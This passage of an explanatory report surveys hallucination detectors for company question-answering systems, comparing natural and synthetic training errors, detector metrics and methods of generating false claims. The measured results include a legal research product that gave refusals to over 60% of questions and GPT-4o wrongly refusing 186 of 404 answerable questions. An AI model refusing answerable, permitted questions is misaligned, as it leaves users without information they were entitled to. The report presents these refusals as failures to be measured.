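# Limits of synthetic training data for detecting real hallucinations in company question-answering systems

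## What a hallucination detector does and why its training data is often synthetic

Many companies let staff or customers ask questions of a language model that answers from the company's own documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages that look relevant to the question and the language model writes an answer from them. Microsoft's product documentation page *Groundedness detection* explains that a model knows only the public data available when it was trained, so private or newer information has to be supplied with the question. The documents can be almost anything a firm keeps. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) includes chat channels, email, support tickets, meeting transcripts and wikis, and *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes finance companies that build separate systems for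 their compliance and legal teams.

A model can be given the right passage and still add things that are not in it. A statement that the supplied documents do not support is a hallucination. A hallucination detector is a second model that takes a document and a claim, and decides whether the document supports the claim. A claim is one checkable statement, usually a sentence of the answer.

An invented case shows the parts at work. An employee asks the company assistant how long she has to file her travel expenses and who approves them. The search step returns one passage from the staff handbook:

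> Employees must file expense reports within 30 days of returning from a trip. Reports above €500 need a department head's approval.

The model answers that she has 30 days after her trip, that her department head must approve the report if the total is over €500, and that Finance pays out within two weeks. The first two claims come from the handbook, but nothing in the passage supports the third, which reads like the others.

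The detector checks each finished answer before the employee sees it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a ready-made one, described in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The service receives the source passage, the question and the answer, and returns a score for how well the source supports the answer. The operator sets a threshold, such as 0.7, and the service replaces any answer that scores lower with a fixed message. The operator can also choose to let those answers through and only record the finding. Microsoft offers a similar product with an optional correction step. In its customer-support example, the answer gives an interest rate of 5% but the source gives 4.5%, and the service returns the sentence with the correct figure.

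An employee cannot tell from a single score for the whole answer which sentence to distrust, and this matters more as answers get longer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured errors per claim and per answer in eight legal question-answering systems. One system, which combined keyword search with OpenAI's GPT-5, answered questions on the GDPR, the European data protection law, and averaged 17.9 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, and half of those contained exactly one. The expenses answer, mostly right with one bad sentence, is therefore fairly ordinary.

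### Grounded, intrinsic and extrinsic

Bergeron and colleagues distinguish three relations between a document and a claim. With the handbook passage as the document, they look like this:

| Claim | What the passage does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Expense reports are due within 30 days of the trip. | Supports it | Grounded |
| Expense reports are due within 60 days of the trip. | Contradicts it | Intrinsic hallucination |
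| Finance pays out within two weeks. | Neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic hallucination |

They then merge the two kinds of hallucination under one label, so that the detector has only two possible verdicts, grounded or hallucinated.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true. Finance may well pay out within two weeks, but the claim still counts as hallucinated because it is checked against the document, not the world. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, separates faithfulness (whether the source supports the claim) from factuality (whether the claim is true) and points out that a claim can have either without the other. If the deadline changed last month and the handbook did not, "within 30 days" is grounded but false, and a detector that works perfectly will let it pass.

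*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defends this restriction because the retrieved documents are the authoritative record in working systems, and the restriction lets anyone audit a claim by reading them. Models are also unreliable on details they supply from memory. For this reason, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, labelled even a plausible remark that a restaurant takes credit cards as a hallucination when the source did not mention it.

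Developers still have to choose how strict a detector should be, and products differ. AWS offers two settings. The older one marks an answer down for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, while the newer one allows both. Suppose the assistant had told the employee that a trip ending on 1 March means filing by 31 March. The date follows from the handbook but is not stated in it, so the two settings could well score the answer differently. People who label examples also have to decide how strict to be, so some of a detector's apparent errors can be disagreements about what counts as a hallucination.

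### Measuring a detector

Suppose a company runs a detector over 1,000 claims and has people check every one. Fifty of the claims turn out to be hallucinated, which makes the base rate (the share of hallucinated claims in the data) 5%. The counts below are invented:

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Grounded claims | 60 | 890 | 950 |

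Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches: 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 40 of 100, or 40%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53,

which stays close to the lower of the two figures, so that a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hallucinated claims (80%) and the accuracy on grounded claims (890 of 950, about 93.7%), which comes to 86.8%.

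Ordinary accuracy is of little use here. This detector is right on 930 of 1,000 claims, or 93%. A detector that never flagged a claim would have a higher accuracy, 95%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss.

The base rate also affects precision and F1, but not recall or balanced accuracy. On a test set with 500 hallucinated and 500 grounded claims, the same detector would catch 400 of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flag about 32 of the grounded ones. Its precision would rise from 40% to about 93% and its F1 from 0.53 to 0.86, even though the detector is no better. This matters because sets of synthetic errors are often half hallucinated by design, as the training set of Bergeron and colleagues is, while the GPT-5 system in the legal study had fewer than two bad claims in a hundred. Balanced accuracy avoids this distortion, but a score of 86.8% doesn't show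 that six in ten of the detector's alarms are false at the original base rate.

Published results use both measures, and they also differ in whether they score whole answers, single claims, or the exact words at fault. Even when two studies score claims, one may treat "file within 30 days and get approval above €500" as one claim and the other as two. Belikova and Rykov conclude that a score reflects both the detector and the test set, and that two scores are directly comparable only if the test sets are sufficiently alike.

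### Natural, elicited and synthetic errors

Training a detector requires examples of hallucinated claims. Belikova and Rykov sort test sets by the origin of their errors, and training data can be sorted the same way.

Natural errors are those a model makes while trying to answer correctly under ordinary conditions. Researchers collect the answers first and then search them for errors, so they don't choose the errors in advance. These errors are the closest to those a deployed system produces, but they are hard to control because their number and form vary with the model and the task.

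Elicited errors, which Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural, are the model's own, but they are produced under conditions designed to make it more likely to fail. PsiloQA, one of the data sets they cover, withholds the document the model needs to answer. Trick questions can also elicit errors. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 open-weight models about people, things and details that were missing from the supplied documents, and counted any specific answer as a fabrication. At the shortest document length tested, the best model fabricated 1.19% of the time. That rate applies to trick questions, so a company cannot treat it as its everyday error rate. Collections of elicited errors also contain too many of whichever failures the method provokes.

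Synthetic errors are errors made on purpose. A program may swap a word in a correct text, or someone may instruct a language model to add errors to it. The dataset's builder controls the number and kind of errors, but their characteristics also depend on the method used to make them, which may leave patterns that natural errors don't have.

The line between natural and semi-natural data is not always clear. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) describe the errors in their test set, TRIVIA+, as organic, meaning natural. To find enough of them, they kept only questions on which a large model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. Nobody altered the answers. But Belikova and Rykov class another collection as semi-natural because its makers picked questions likely to cause failures, and by that standard TRIVIA+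 is closer to semi-natural too.

### Why builders make errors to order

A company can avoid training a detector by prompting a large general model, called an LLM judge, to check each answer. Chen and colleagues found that LLM judges often rivalled detectors trained for the task. But some firms need a detector that runs on their own machines. Bergeron and colleagues trained one for such firms, citing finance and other industries with strict compliance rules. Their detector has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model of that size has to learn the task from examples, and they used about 75,000.

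Natural errors are a poor source for that many examples. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to label. Their paper introduces HaluCheck, a collection of about 42,000 pairs of correct and corrupted texts.

Published figures support each of these complaints. At the GPT-5 legal system's 1.5% rate, a team would have to check roughly 67,000 claims against the sources to find 1,000 hallucinated ones. The checking is slow and people often make mistakes. Chen and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training and measured their individual accuracy at about 77%, so they collected up to six labels for each item. Models also differ in how often they hallucinate. Roig found that on the same trap questions, GLM 4.5 fabricated less than 2% of the time and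 DeepSeek V3 nearly 29%. A firm that labels one model's errors and then switches to another model may find that its expensive dataset no longer represents the errors of the system it runs.

Real company documents are also hard to obtain. *WinSyn* (2026), a paper on generating workplace test data, notes that they are rarely available to researchers because they contain private, proprietary and compliance-sensitive material. Confidentiality also restricts the cheapest source of labels. According to *CoverSynth* (2026), it limits the use of crowd workers on regulated documents, which leaves the labelling to the firm's own experts. Their time is expensive, and one document-retrieval test set took 12,000 hours to annotate. Sun and colleagues avoided these restrictions by generating about 500,000 documents for an imaginary software company.

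Inserting errors deliberately removes the need for annotation, because the label and location of each error are already known. Qiu and colleagues start from a text they take to be correct, instruct a language model to change a chosen part of it, and keep both versions. If the model changes "30 days" to "60 days" in a sentence from a company handbook, the claim is labeled as hallucinated, the error is located in the number, and the original wording serves as the correction. The dataset's builder can also choose the proportion of each type of claim. Bergeron and colleagues made half of their claims grounded, a quarter intrinsic hallucinations and a quarter extrinsic ones. They drew all of them from public web pages, so no company had to share confidential documents.

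The labels assigned automatically to synthetic examples can be wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that a model told to write a falsehood sometimes fails to, and that examples labeled correct can contain natural hallucinations nobody noticed. Both problems leave examples with the wrong label, which is called label noise.

The larger doubt is whether a detector trained on synthetic errors will catch the errors a deployed system makes, as it must when a company has only synthetic errors to train on. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on errors that a model had written on request, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 on further errors of that kind. The same method, trained and tested on natural errors, reached 0.66 to 0.67. The synthetic errors were therefore much easier to detect, but the comparison does not show how well a detector trained on them would detect natural ones. Qiu and colleagues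 do report, however, that fine-tuning on their own synthetic data did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar data.

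## Which errors company question-answering systems make

A team needs to know what real errors look like to create realistic synthetic ones. Most of the evidence on real errors comes from studies of everyday web questions, a car manual and US law. A few companies have also described their own assistants' failures, usually without releasing the assistants' answers.

### RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth from 17,790 answers by six language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. Each model answered everyday questions from three retrieved web passages, described restaurants and bars from database records, and summarised news articles. For the questions, the models were instructed to use only the passages and to decline if the passages did not contain the answer. The errors are natural because nobody made the tasks harder on purpose.

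The annotators, who had degrees in English, communications or a related subject, marked the exact words that were wrong. Two of them labelled each answer, and answers on which they differed considerably got a third review. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but 78.8% on which words were wrong.

They also sorted the errors into four types: evident and subtle conflicts, which contradict the source (intrinsic hallucinations), and evident and subtle baseless information, which the source does not contain (extrinsic hallucinations). The last three columns give each type's share of the hallucinated text in each task.

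| Type | Source | Answer | Questions | Descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The best ultrasound pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks | The best pictures are between 20 and 32 weeks | 8% | 49% | 33% |
| Subtle conflict | It is hard to find a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeaway | It offers takeaway and delivery | 76% | 43% | 59% |
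| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions | 16% | 8% | 5% |

The shares are calculated from Ogasa and Arase (2025), *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, which counts the hallucinated tokens (words or pieces of words) in RAGTruth's test portion. Counting tokens gives long errors more weight. An invented sentence may add twenty tokens and a wrong deadline only one, so conflicts probably make up more than 8% of the separate errors in question answering. The question-answering column also covers only 160 answers with errors. Still, Niu and colleagues also found that baseless information was much more common than conflict across the whole collection, especially in question answering. By that measure, an invented payment date is a more typical error than a 30-day deadline changed to 60 days, although Bergeron and colleagues trained their detector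 on equal numbers of both kinds.

The annotators noted that 29% of the hallucinated spans (marked stretches of words) in question answering might well be true. A model told to write falsehoods for synthetic data is unlikely to produce many of these. Real errors also cluster towards the end of answers, so a program that alters a sentence at random would put too many near the beginning.

It is less certain that RAGTruth reflects the errors of current systems, because all six of its models date from 2023. GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 answers to questions (about 5%), while the smallest Llama 2 model did so in 510 (about 52%). The four open-weight models produced about 95% of the hallucinated spans in question answering, so a detector trained on RAGTruth learns mostly from their mistakes.

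The labels are also incomplete. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compares them with a relabelled version of the collection, which adds 3,540 hallucinated spans. In 676 cases the original annotators had marked nothing. The largest group of additions (39%) is generalisations that go further than the source, and 25% are errors of number or logic. In one such error, the source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer said "100 passengers and 5 crew". If the new labels are right, the original shares understate how common the errors that people find hardest to notice are.

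### A car manual

*DelucionQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a source closer to a company document, the manual of the 2023 Jeep Gladiator. A language model drafted questions from the manual. The researchers removed unrealistic questions, reworded others and added missing ones, for a total of 913. They searched the manual with four retrieval methods and had GPT-3.5 answer from the results. Crowd workers labelled each sentence in 2,038 of the answers as supported by the retrieved text, in conflict with it, or neither.

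At least one sentence lacked support in 738 answers (36%). Conflicts were very rare, and an expert who rechecked a sample of 30 answers found none. As in RAGTruth, the model's errors were mostly added information that had no support.

When asked how to activate voice recognition, the model suggested saying "Hey Uconnect" or "Hey Chrysler", but neither command exists. The search had not returned the right instructions, and Sadat and colleagues suspect that the model imitated "Hey Google" and "Hey Siri", which are common in training data. Another answer put the range of the key fob at several hundred feet. This contradicts the manual, which gives 66 feet, but the search had not returned enough of the manual to answer the question. Whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic can therefore depend on what the search returned.

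Retrieving too much text also caused errors. One answer about emissions inspections was correct except for its last sentence, which the model made up from unrelated text about a warning light. When a different retrieval method returned different extra text, the model made up a different last sentence.

The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 23% to 46% across the retrieval methods, but the researchers also varied the wording of the instructions, so retrieval alone may not explain the range. Two of the methods used the same instructions, which makes comparing them fairer. Of the answers based on the single best search result, 29% contained hallucinations, compared with 23% of those based on the best three, though only 258 of the three-result answers remained after filtering.

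### Legal research tools

Unlike the two collections, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested paid products. It covered three that answer lawyers' questions from legal databases: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research (on the Westlaw platform) and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them in advance, so that they could not pick questions they knew the products would get wrong. There were 80 general research questions, 70 whose answers depended on the place or date, 30 that asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise. The researchers entered the questions by hand and reviewed the answers themselves.

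The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and the Westlaw tool 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, such as refusals, to more than 60%. These figures describe the products in the first half of 2024, and they are not everyday error rates because the questions included deliberate traps.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. A misgrounded answer is correct, but it cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. Their example is an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

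This definition is wider than the one a detector uses. In a trial run before the study, Lexis+ AI gave a legal standard from an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a later case, still valid, that described the old standard. A detector that compared the answer with the cited text could classify it as supported, even though the answer was wrong because the law had changed. The 17% to 33% therefore includes some errors that a detector can't find by comparing the answer with the retrieved text.

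### Company deployments

The most detailed figures from a working company system come from Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*. Their main product is a set of synthetic errors in Korean financial conversations, but they also report a field test of a deployed finance chatbot. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for problems of any kind. Financial experts examined 434 of those more closely and confirmed 224 as hallucinations:

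| What went wrong | Answers | Under the definitions used here |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | 73 | Extrinsic |
| Answered although the passages lacked the evidence | 65 | Extrinsic |
| Wrong number | 22 | Intrinsic |
| Misunderstood financial term | 11 | Intrinsic |
| Inconsistent with the earlier conversation | 11 | Intrinsic, if the conversation counts as a source |
| Changed a qualifying word | 1 | Intrinsic |
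| Gave an opinion | 9 | Extrinsic, or not checkable |
| Ignored a condition, misread the question or drifted off topic | 21 | Not necessarily a hallucination |
| Refused although the evidence was there | 11 | Not a hallucination |

Excluding the last two rows leaves 192 answers, of which 45 (23%) are contradictions. Additions are again the majority, but contradictions are common enough that a detector needs to account for them.

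Cho and colleagues estimate that 21.9% of all the chatbot's answers contained a hallucination. To get this figure, they took the 51.6% rate confirmed in the close inspection of 434 flagged answers and applied it to all 960 flagged answers. The estimate is sound only if the 434 were typical of the rest and the assessors missed few hallucinations in the answers they did not flag. It also includes the refusals and irrelevant answers in the last two rows.

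The mix of errors may be quite different with another model. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 404 questions from their test set, and a third model judged the answers. GPT-4o wrongly refused to answer 186 times and answered without evidence 14 times. Gemini wrongly refused 3 times and answered without evidence 44 times. A company that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini would need its detector to catch about three times as many answers without evidence.

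An assistant that cites its sources can also get the citations wrong. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long trial at Bloomberg, the financial data company, in which 55 employees asked an internal assistant about 4,000 questions. The assistant invented links to pages that the search had not returned, and it cited real documents that did not contain the claim. Sometimes it cited the right document, but one so long that employees struggled to find the relevant text. The paper gives no counts for these failures during the trial.

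It does measure the invented links afterwards, using about 500 of the questions and two open-weight Llama models. With ordinary instructions to cite sources, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's cited at least one page that the search had not returned. When the instructions required a citation after every sentence, the figures rose to 54% and 23%. These are not rates of hallucinated claims, because an answer can include an invented link without making a false claim. A detector that reads only the passage and the claim would miss the link.

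### Sources of error in company documents

Some of these failures have causes that are common in company data but rare in collections of web questions. The expenses handbook can illustrate these causes, though the published evidence for them varies widely.

A search index may contain several versions of the same policy. Suppose last year's handbook allowed 60 days and the current one does not. If the search returns only the old version, the answer "you have 60 days" is grounded but wrong, like the overruled legal standard. If it returns both, one passage supports the claim and the other contradicts it, and the detector cannot tell whether the claim is correct without knowing which version is in force. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) lists disagreement between retrieved passages as a known kind of conflict in such systems. The assessors of the Korean chatbot flagged outdated documents as one of the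 problems, but Cho and colleagues give no separate figure for them, so how often this happens is unknown.

Tables and forms cause errors through their layout and their empty fields. If nobody has filled in "receipt attached" on an expense form, the model may answer that there is no receipt. Niu and colleagues measured this kind of error in descriptions of restaurant records, not company forms. They attributed 17.7% of the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth's descriptions to empty fields, which the models often read as "no". The share was 59% for GPT-4, otherwise one of the two most reliable models. Synthetic errors made from ordinary paragraphs would not include errors caused by empty fields.

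The best evidence from a working system is for errors caused by incomplete retrieval. For example, the search might return the handbook's sentence about the deadline but not the next one, about approval, and the model might fill the gap with "your line manager approves the report". In 65 of the 224 confirmed cases in the Korean field test, the system answered without the necessary evidence.

An answer can also combine facts from two documents incorrectly. If one retrieved document gives employees 30 days to file and another gives contractors 14, the model may tell an employee they have 14 days. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) includes a similar case from RAGTruth, about two American employment laws. In the source passage, one law applied to private employers with four to fifteen employees. The answer assigned that range to the other law and invented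 a threshold for the first.

None of these studies counted such mix-ups separately, but detectors do badly on the wider class of conflicts. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection*, trained on RAGTruth, found 87.6% of the evident baseless text in answers to questions but only 14.0% of the evident conflicts. The paper attributes this gap to how closely a conflicting claim resembles something in the source. Ogasa and Arase saw a similar gap when they trained a Llama 3 model on RAGTruth. Their model found 63.8% of the evident baseless tokens and 7.8% of the conflicting ones.

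Dropped conditions and exceptions are harder to count. "Your department head must approve the report" leaves out the €500 limit, which makes the rule apply to everyone. If the handbook elsewhere exempts staff on long assignments from the 30-day deadline, "you have 30 days" may be wrong for the person asking, even though a sentence in the handbook supports it. The relabelled RAGTruth suggests that annotators often overlook overgeneral statements, though that category is broader than dropped conditions. In the Korean field test, ten answers failed to satisfy a condition in the customer's question, and one changed a qualifying word. The ten do not measure how often the chatbot left out an exception in a document.

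Finally, some sentences can't be checked, such as the closing remark "I hope this helps" or the advice "it is wise to file early." The annotators of the car-manual answers had only three labels, none of them for a sentence without a claim, so a polite closing remark could count as unsupported. Refusals are hard to check for a different reason. To verify "The handbook does not give a payment date," a detector would have to read everything the search returned, because no single sentence supports the claim. Sadat and colleagues set aside 240 cases in which the model declined to answer, and an expert found that the retrieved text contained the answer in 20 of them.

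### How much production data is public

Companies have released very little of the evidence behind these accounts. Cho and colleagues published only totals because the raw cases contain customers' conversations. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) tested a detector on a chatbot at Forvia, a car-parts supplier, but the labelled answers are confidential. The test set had 67 answers drawn from 23 internal documents, and only 31 of the answers contained hallucinations, so each one the detector misses lowers the measured recall by more than three percentage points.

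Some figures that look like field results are illustrative. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe an insurer whose claims system cut its hallucination rate from 28% to 8%. They work for FlowX.AI, which sells such systems, and they make clear that the figures do not come from a customer.

The RAGTruth and DelucionQA datasets are public and labeled, but a company that uses them as its model of real errors is relying on mistakes that 2023 language models made with web passages, restaurant records, news articles and one car manual.

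## How synthetic claims are generated

A training example for a detector consists of a document, a claim and a label. To make a hallucinated example, a team can write a claim that the document does not support, or take a supported claim and remove its support from the document. The method largely determines which kinds of errors the examples contain. The handbook passage from the expenses example, with its 30-day filing deadline and approval rule for reports above €500, can illustrate each method.

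### Rule-based corruption

The oldest method needs no language model to write the errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, describe a version that Kryscinski and colleagues published in 2020 for checking summaries of news articles. A program takes a reference summary, assumes that it is correct, and applies a change from a fixed list. On sentences based on the handbook, the changes might look like this:

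| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a name or noun | Employees must file within 30 days. | Department heads must file within 30 days. |
| Swap a number | Employees must file within 30 days. | Employees must file within 500 days. |
| Swap a pronoun | Employees need their department head's approval above €500. | Employees need her department head's approval above €500. |
| Negate | Employees must file within 30 days. | Employees must not file within 30 days. |

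The program also adds noise, such as a repeated word. It rewords some correct summaries by translating them into another language and back, which gives the grounded examples some variety.

Using a program to edit sentences costs almost nothing, but nearly all the errors it produces are contradictions one word away from the original, and some are sentences that no current model would write. Such a program would never add an unsupported claim like "Finance pays out within two weeks", although unsupported additions outnumber contradictions in RAGTruth, the car-manual answers and the Korean field test.

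The labels can be wrong too. The program would label the first altered sentence in the table hallucinated, but the sentence is arguably still true because department heads are employees. Unaltered summaries can also be wrong. One of the two news collections that Goyal and Durrett studied uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, and they cite an estimate that about 75% of these summaries are noisy or contain unsupported statements. A program that treats these summaries as correct gives many of them false "grounded" labels.

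Goyal and Durrett also tried a less mechanical method, in which a paraphrasing model reworded each summary and they kept its tenth-ranked output, expecting lower-ranked outputs to be more likely to contain errors. Neither method produced the mix of errors they found in real summaries, and detectors trained on the resulting data did poorly on real errors.

### Asking a model for a false claim

A language model can write errors that no list of rules covers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, started from existing questions, each with a right answer and a supporting passage, and had ChatGPT write a wrong answer. Their instructions described four ways to go wrong, with examples of each:

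- contradict the passage or make something up
- misunderstand the question
- answer too generally or too specifically
- draw a conclusion that the passage does not allow

In one example, the passage gives US Highway 60 as the route to a certain road, and the wrong answer is Highway 70. The wrong answer could be at most about five words longer than the right one, so its length would not reveal that it was wrong.

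Suppose the question is how long an employee has to file, and the right answer is "30 days after the trip". The four patterns might produce "60 days after the trip", "your department head", "within a limited time" and "by the end of the next month". "Within a limited time" is vague, but the handbook supports it. A detector trained to reject it would learn to flag unhelpful answers as hallucinations.

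ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers for each question, one after reading all the instructions at once and the other after receiving them in stages during a conversation. It then chose the better answer. Each example in the selection prompt paired a right answer with a wrong one, but the two answers ChatGPT had to choose between were both meant to be wrong, so it would be expected to pick the one that looked more correct. Li and colleagues collected 30,000 hallucinated samples this way, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summaries.

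This selection step makes the errors harder to spot, but it can also make the labels less accurate. If one of the two answers happens to be right, a selector meant to find the right answer should choose it, and that correct answer then enters the collection labelled as hallucinated.

Bergeron and colleagues dispensed with the question and the right answer. They gave Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, a web text and asked for one claim about it. To make the texts less like web pages, they first had the model rewrite each one in one of 18 styles, including a formal report, a letter and a meeting summary. A separate prompt produced each type of claim:

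| Type | Main requirement | Possible result from the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The text explicitly supports the claim | Expense reports are due within 30 days of a trip. |
| Intrinsic | The claim is fluent and contradicts the text, but is "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read" | Employees have a full year to file and never need approval. |
| Extrinsic | The claim is plausible, but checking it requires outside knowledge | Finance pays out within two weeks. |

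An obvious contradiction is unlikely to be true by accident, but asking for one steers the model away from the conflicts that detectors most often miss. Bergeron and colleagues give the example of a news item about Apple, whose shares hit a record after the company beat forecasts, briefly valuing it at $900 billion. In the contradicting claim, the shares fall sharply, the valuation drops below $600 billion and the company misses its forecasts. Examples that reverse every fact do little to train a detector to catch a claim such as "your department head must approve the report", which differs from the handbook only in omitting the €500 limit.

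The extrinsic prompt comes closer to the most common real error, but its labels depend on the model detecting everything the text implies. For example, a model could offer "A €600 report needs a department head's approval" as an extrinsic claim because the figure isn't in the handbook, even though the handbook implies the claim. Bergeron and colleagues generated 86,024 claims and later filtered out about 12% of them. They acknowledge that the claims may still miss the nuances of real hallucinations.

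Each text also has only one claim, so the detector is never trained on both a grounded and a hallucinated claim about the same text. If hallucinated claims tend to sound different, perhaps more dramatic, the detector can learn to classify claims by tone and rely less on the text.

### Editing a real answer

A company that already runs an assistant can use the assistant's answers as a source of realistic text. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024), Zhang, Gangal and colleagues at the company ASAPP had GPT-4 rewrite such answers in two ways. For a hallucinated version, GPT-4 removed, replaced or added a short piece of information while keeping the length about the same. The error was meant to be hard to notice. For a faithful version, GPT-4 lightly edited the answer so that the source supported everything in it.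 The researchers did not tell GPT-4 which types of error to make.

The assistant's answer about expenses contains an unsupported sentence about when Finance pays out. A hallucinated rewrite might include the claim that the department head must approve the report "in writing". The faithful rewrite should delete the sentence about Finance. Both keep the assistant's usual wording, so a detector can't separate them as easily by writing style. Each rewrite cost less than one US cent, compared with about 20 cents for a human label.

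Unlike many papers on generation, this one tested its detector on natural errors. The researchers simulated a chatbot by having GPT-4 reply to users from supplied facts, and crowd workers judged the replies. The test set contained the 312 replies with the clearest judgements, so it is probably easier than everyday use. The researchers trained the same small model on three synthetic collections. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.76 with the rewritten answers, 0.70 with HaluEval's data and 0.63 with FADE, an older collection that alters names in human-written replies.

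Zhang and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand to see why the collections differed:

| Pattern | Chatbot's own errors | Rewritten answers | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail to something already mentioned | 54% | 53% | 44% | 16% |
| Brings in a new name or thing | 5% | 16% | 37% | 68% |
| Fits none of the named patterns | 31% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

The rewritten answers match the chatbot's errors well on the most common pattern. But nearly a third of the chatbot's errors fit none of the patterns the researchers had named, and GPT-4 rarely produced errors like these. Deliberately generated errors seem to be more recognisable than those a model makes while answering questions.

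The labels on the faithful rewrites were often wrong. The researchers checked 100 of the chatbot's answers along with the rewrites. Only 41 of the original answers were faithful, and 51 were after GPT-4 edited them for faithfulness. It fixed 11 of the 59 unfaithful answers and made one faithful answer unfaithful. Almost half of the examples labelled grounded therefore contained a hallucination, while only 5% of those labelled hallucinated were faithful. The edits still helped, since F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.68 when the researchers used the unedited answers as grounded examples.

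A company with a more accurate assistant would probably have less trouble here, since most of its answers would be faithful before any editing. The method may not carry over to company documents, however. Zhang and colleagues tested only dialogue, and their main source was short facts from a database. When they applied the same detector to conversations based on longer texts, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.46 for random guessing.

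### Choosing the errors and matching the style

*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues at Amazon, 2024) describes a method that lets a team specify the errors that worry it. Someone writes a short description of each error pattern, with one example, and a language model applies the pattern to correct answers, writing three candidates for each answer and pattern. A language model also judges the candidates, scoring them from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more hallucinated and more plausible ones. The best candidate enters the training set.

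The method also tries to remove differences in style. If the correct answers are short and casual but the model writes long, formal errors, a detector can score well by learning to spot formality. Xie and colleagues therefore have a model read the correct answers in batches and list features such as tone and length. The model then condenses the lists into a few guidelines, which go into the instructions for writing errors.

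For the handbook, a team could describe the pattern "leaves out a condition that limits a rule" and generate the claim "Your department head must approve your expense report." None of the earlier methods is designed to produce this error. The same approach could cover empty form fields or facts combined from two policies, if someone has noticed the assistant making those mistakes.

Xie and colleagues tried three patterns that were mostly less subtle: nonsensical replies, irrelevant content and inconsistent names or things. They used three collections of conversations and six models to generate the errors. Detectors trained on the results averaged an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for language models given only instructions and examples. But all the test errors came from the same generation method, so these scores do not measure how well the detectors would find real errors.

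A more useful experiment left one pattern out of the training data. On one of the collections, the F1 for inconsistent names fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when the detector had seen no examples of them. The F1 for nonsensical replies stayed at 0.93 when those were left out, presumably because nonsense is easy to recognise without training examples. When the training data combined errors from several generating models, the F1 for names fell less, from 0.83 to 0.76. A detector may therefore miss a subtle pattern if the team building it doesn't think to include that pattern in the training data.

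Specifying the patterns mattered more than matching the style. When the researchers removed the patterns from the instructions, the model wrote errors that were easier to catch, and the average F1 across detectors rose from 0.908 to 0.973. Removing the style guidelines raised it only to 0.917.

Some of the labels do not fit a detector that compares claims with documents. If an employee asks about the filing deadline and the assistant replies that reports above €500 need approval, the reply is irrelevant but grounded, yet the irrelevant-content pattern would label it hallucinated. Xie and colleagues also used equal numbers of each pattern and caution that the mix and the resulting scores may differ in production.

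### Removing evidence from the document

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) left HaluEval out of their test collection because they considered errors written on request unnatural. They devised two methods for making training data without asking a model to write a false claim. Both start with a claim that is probably correct and produce examples in which the document lacks something needed to support it.

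The first method, claim-to-document, starts with a claim written by a person and builds documents around it. For example, the claim might be "Expense reports are due within 30 days of a trip, and those above €500 need a department head's approval."

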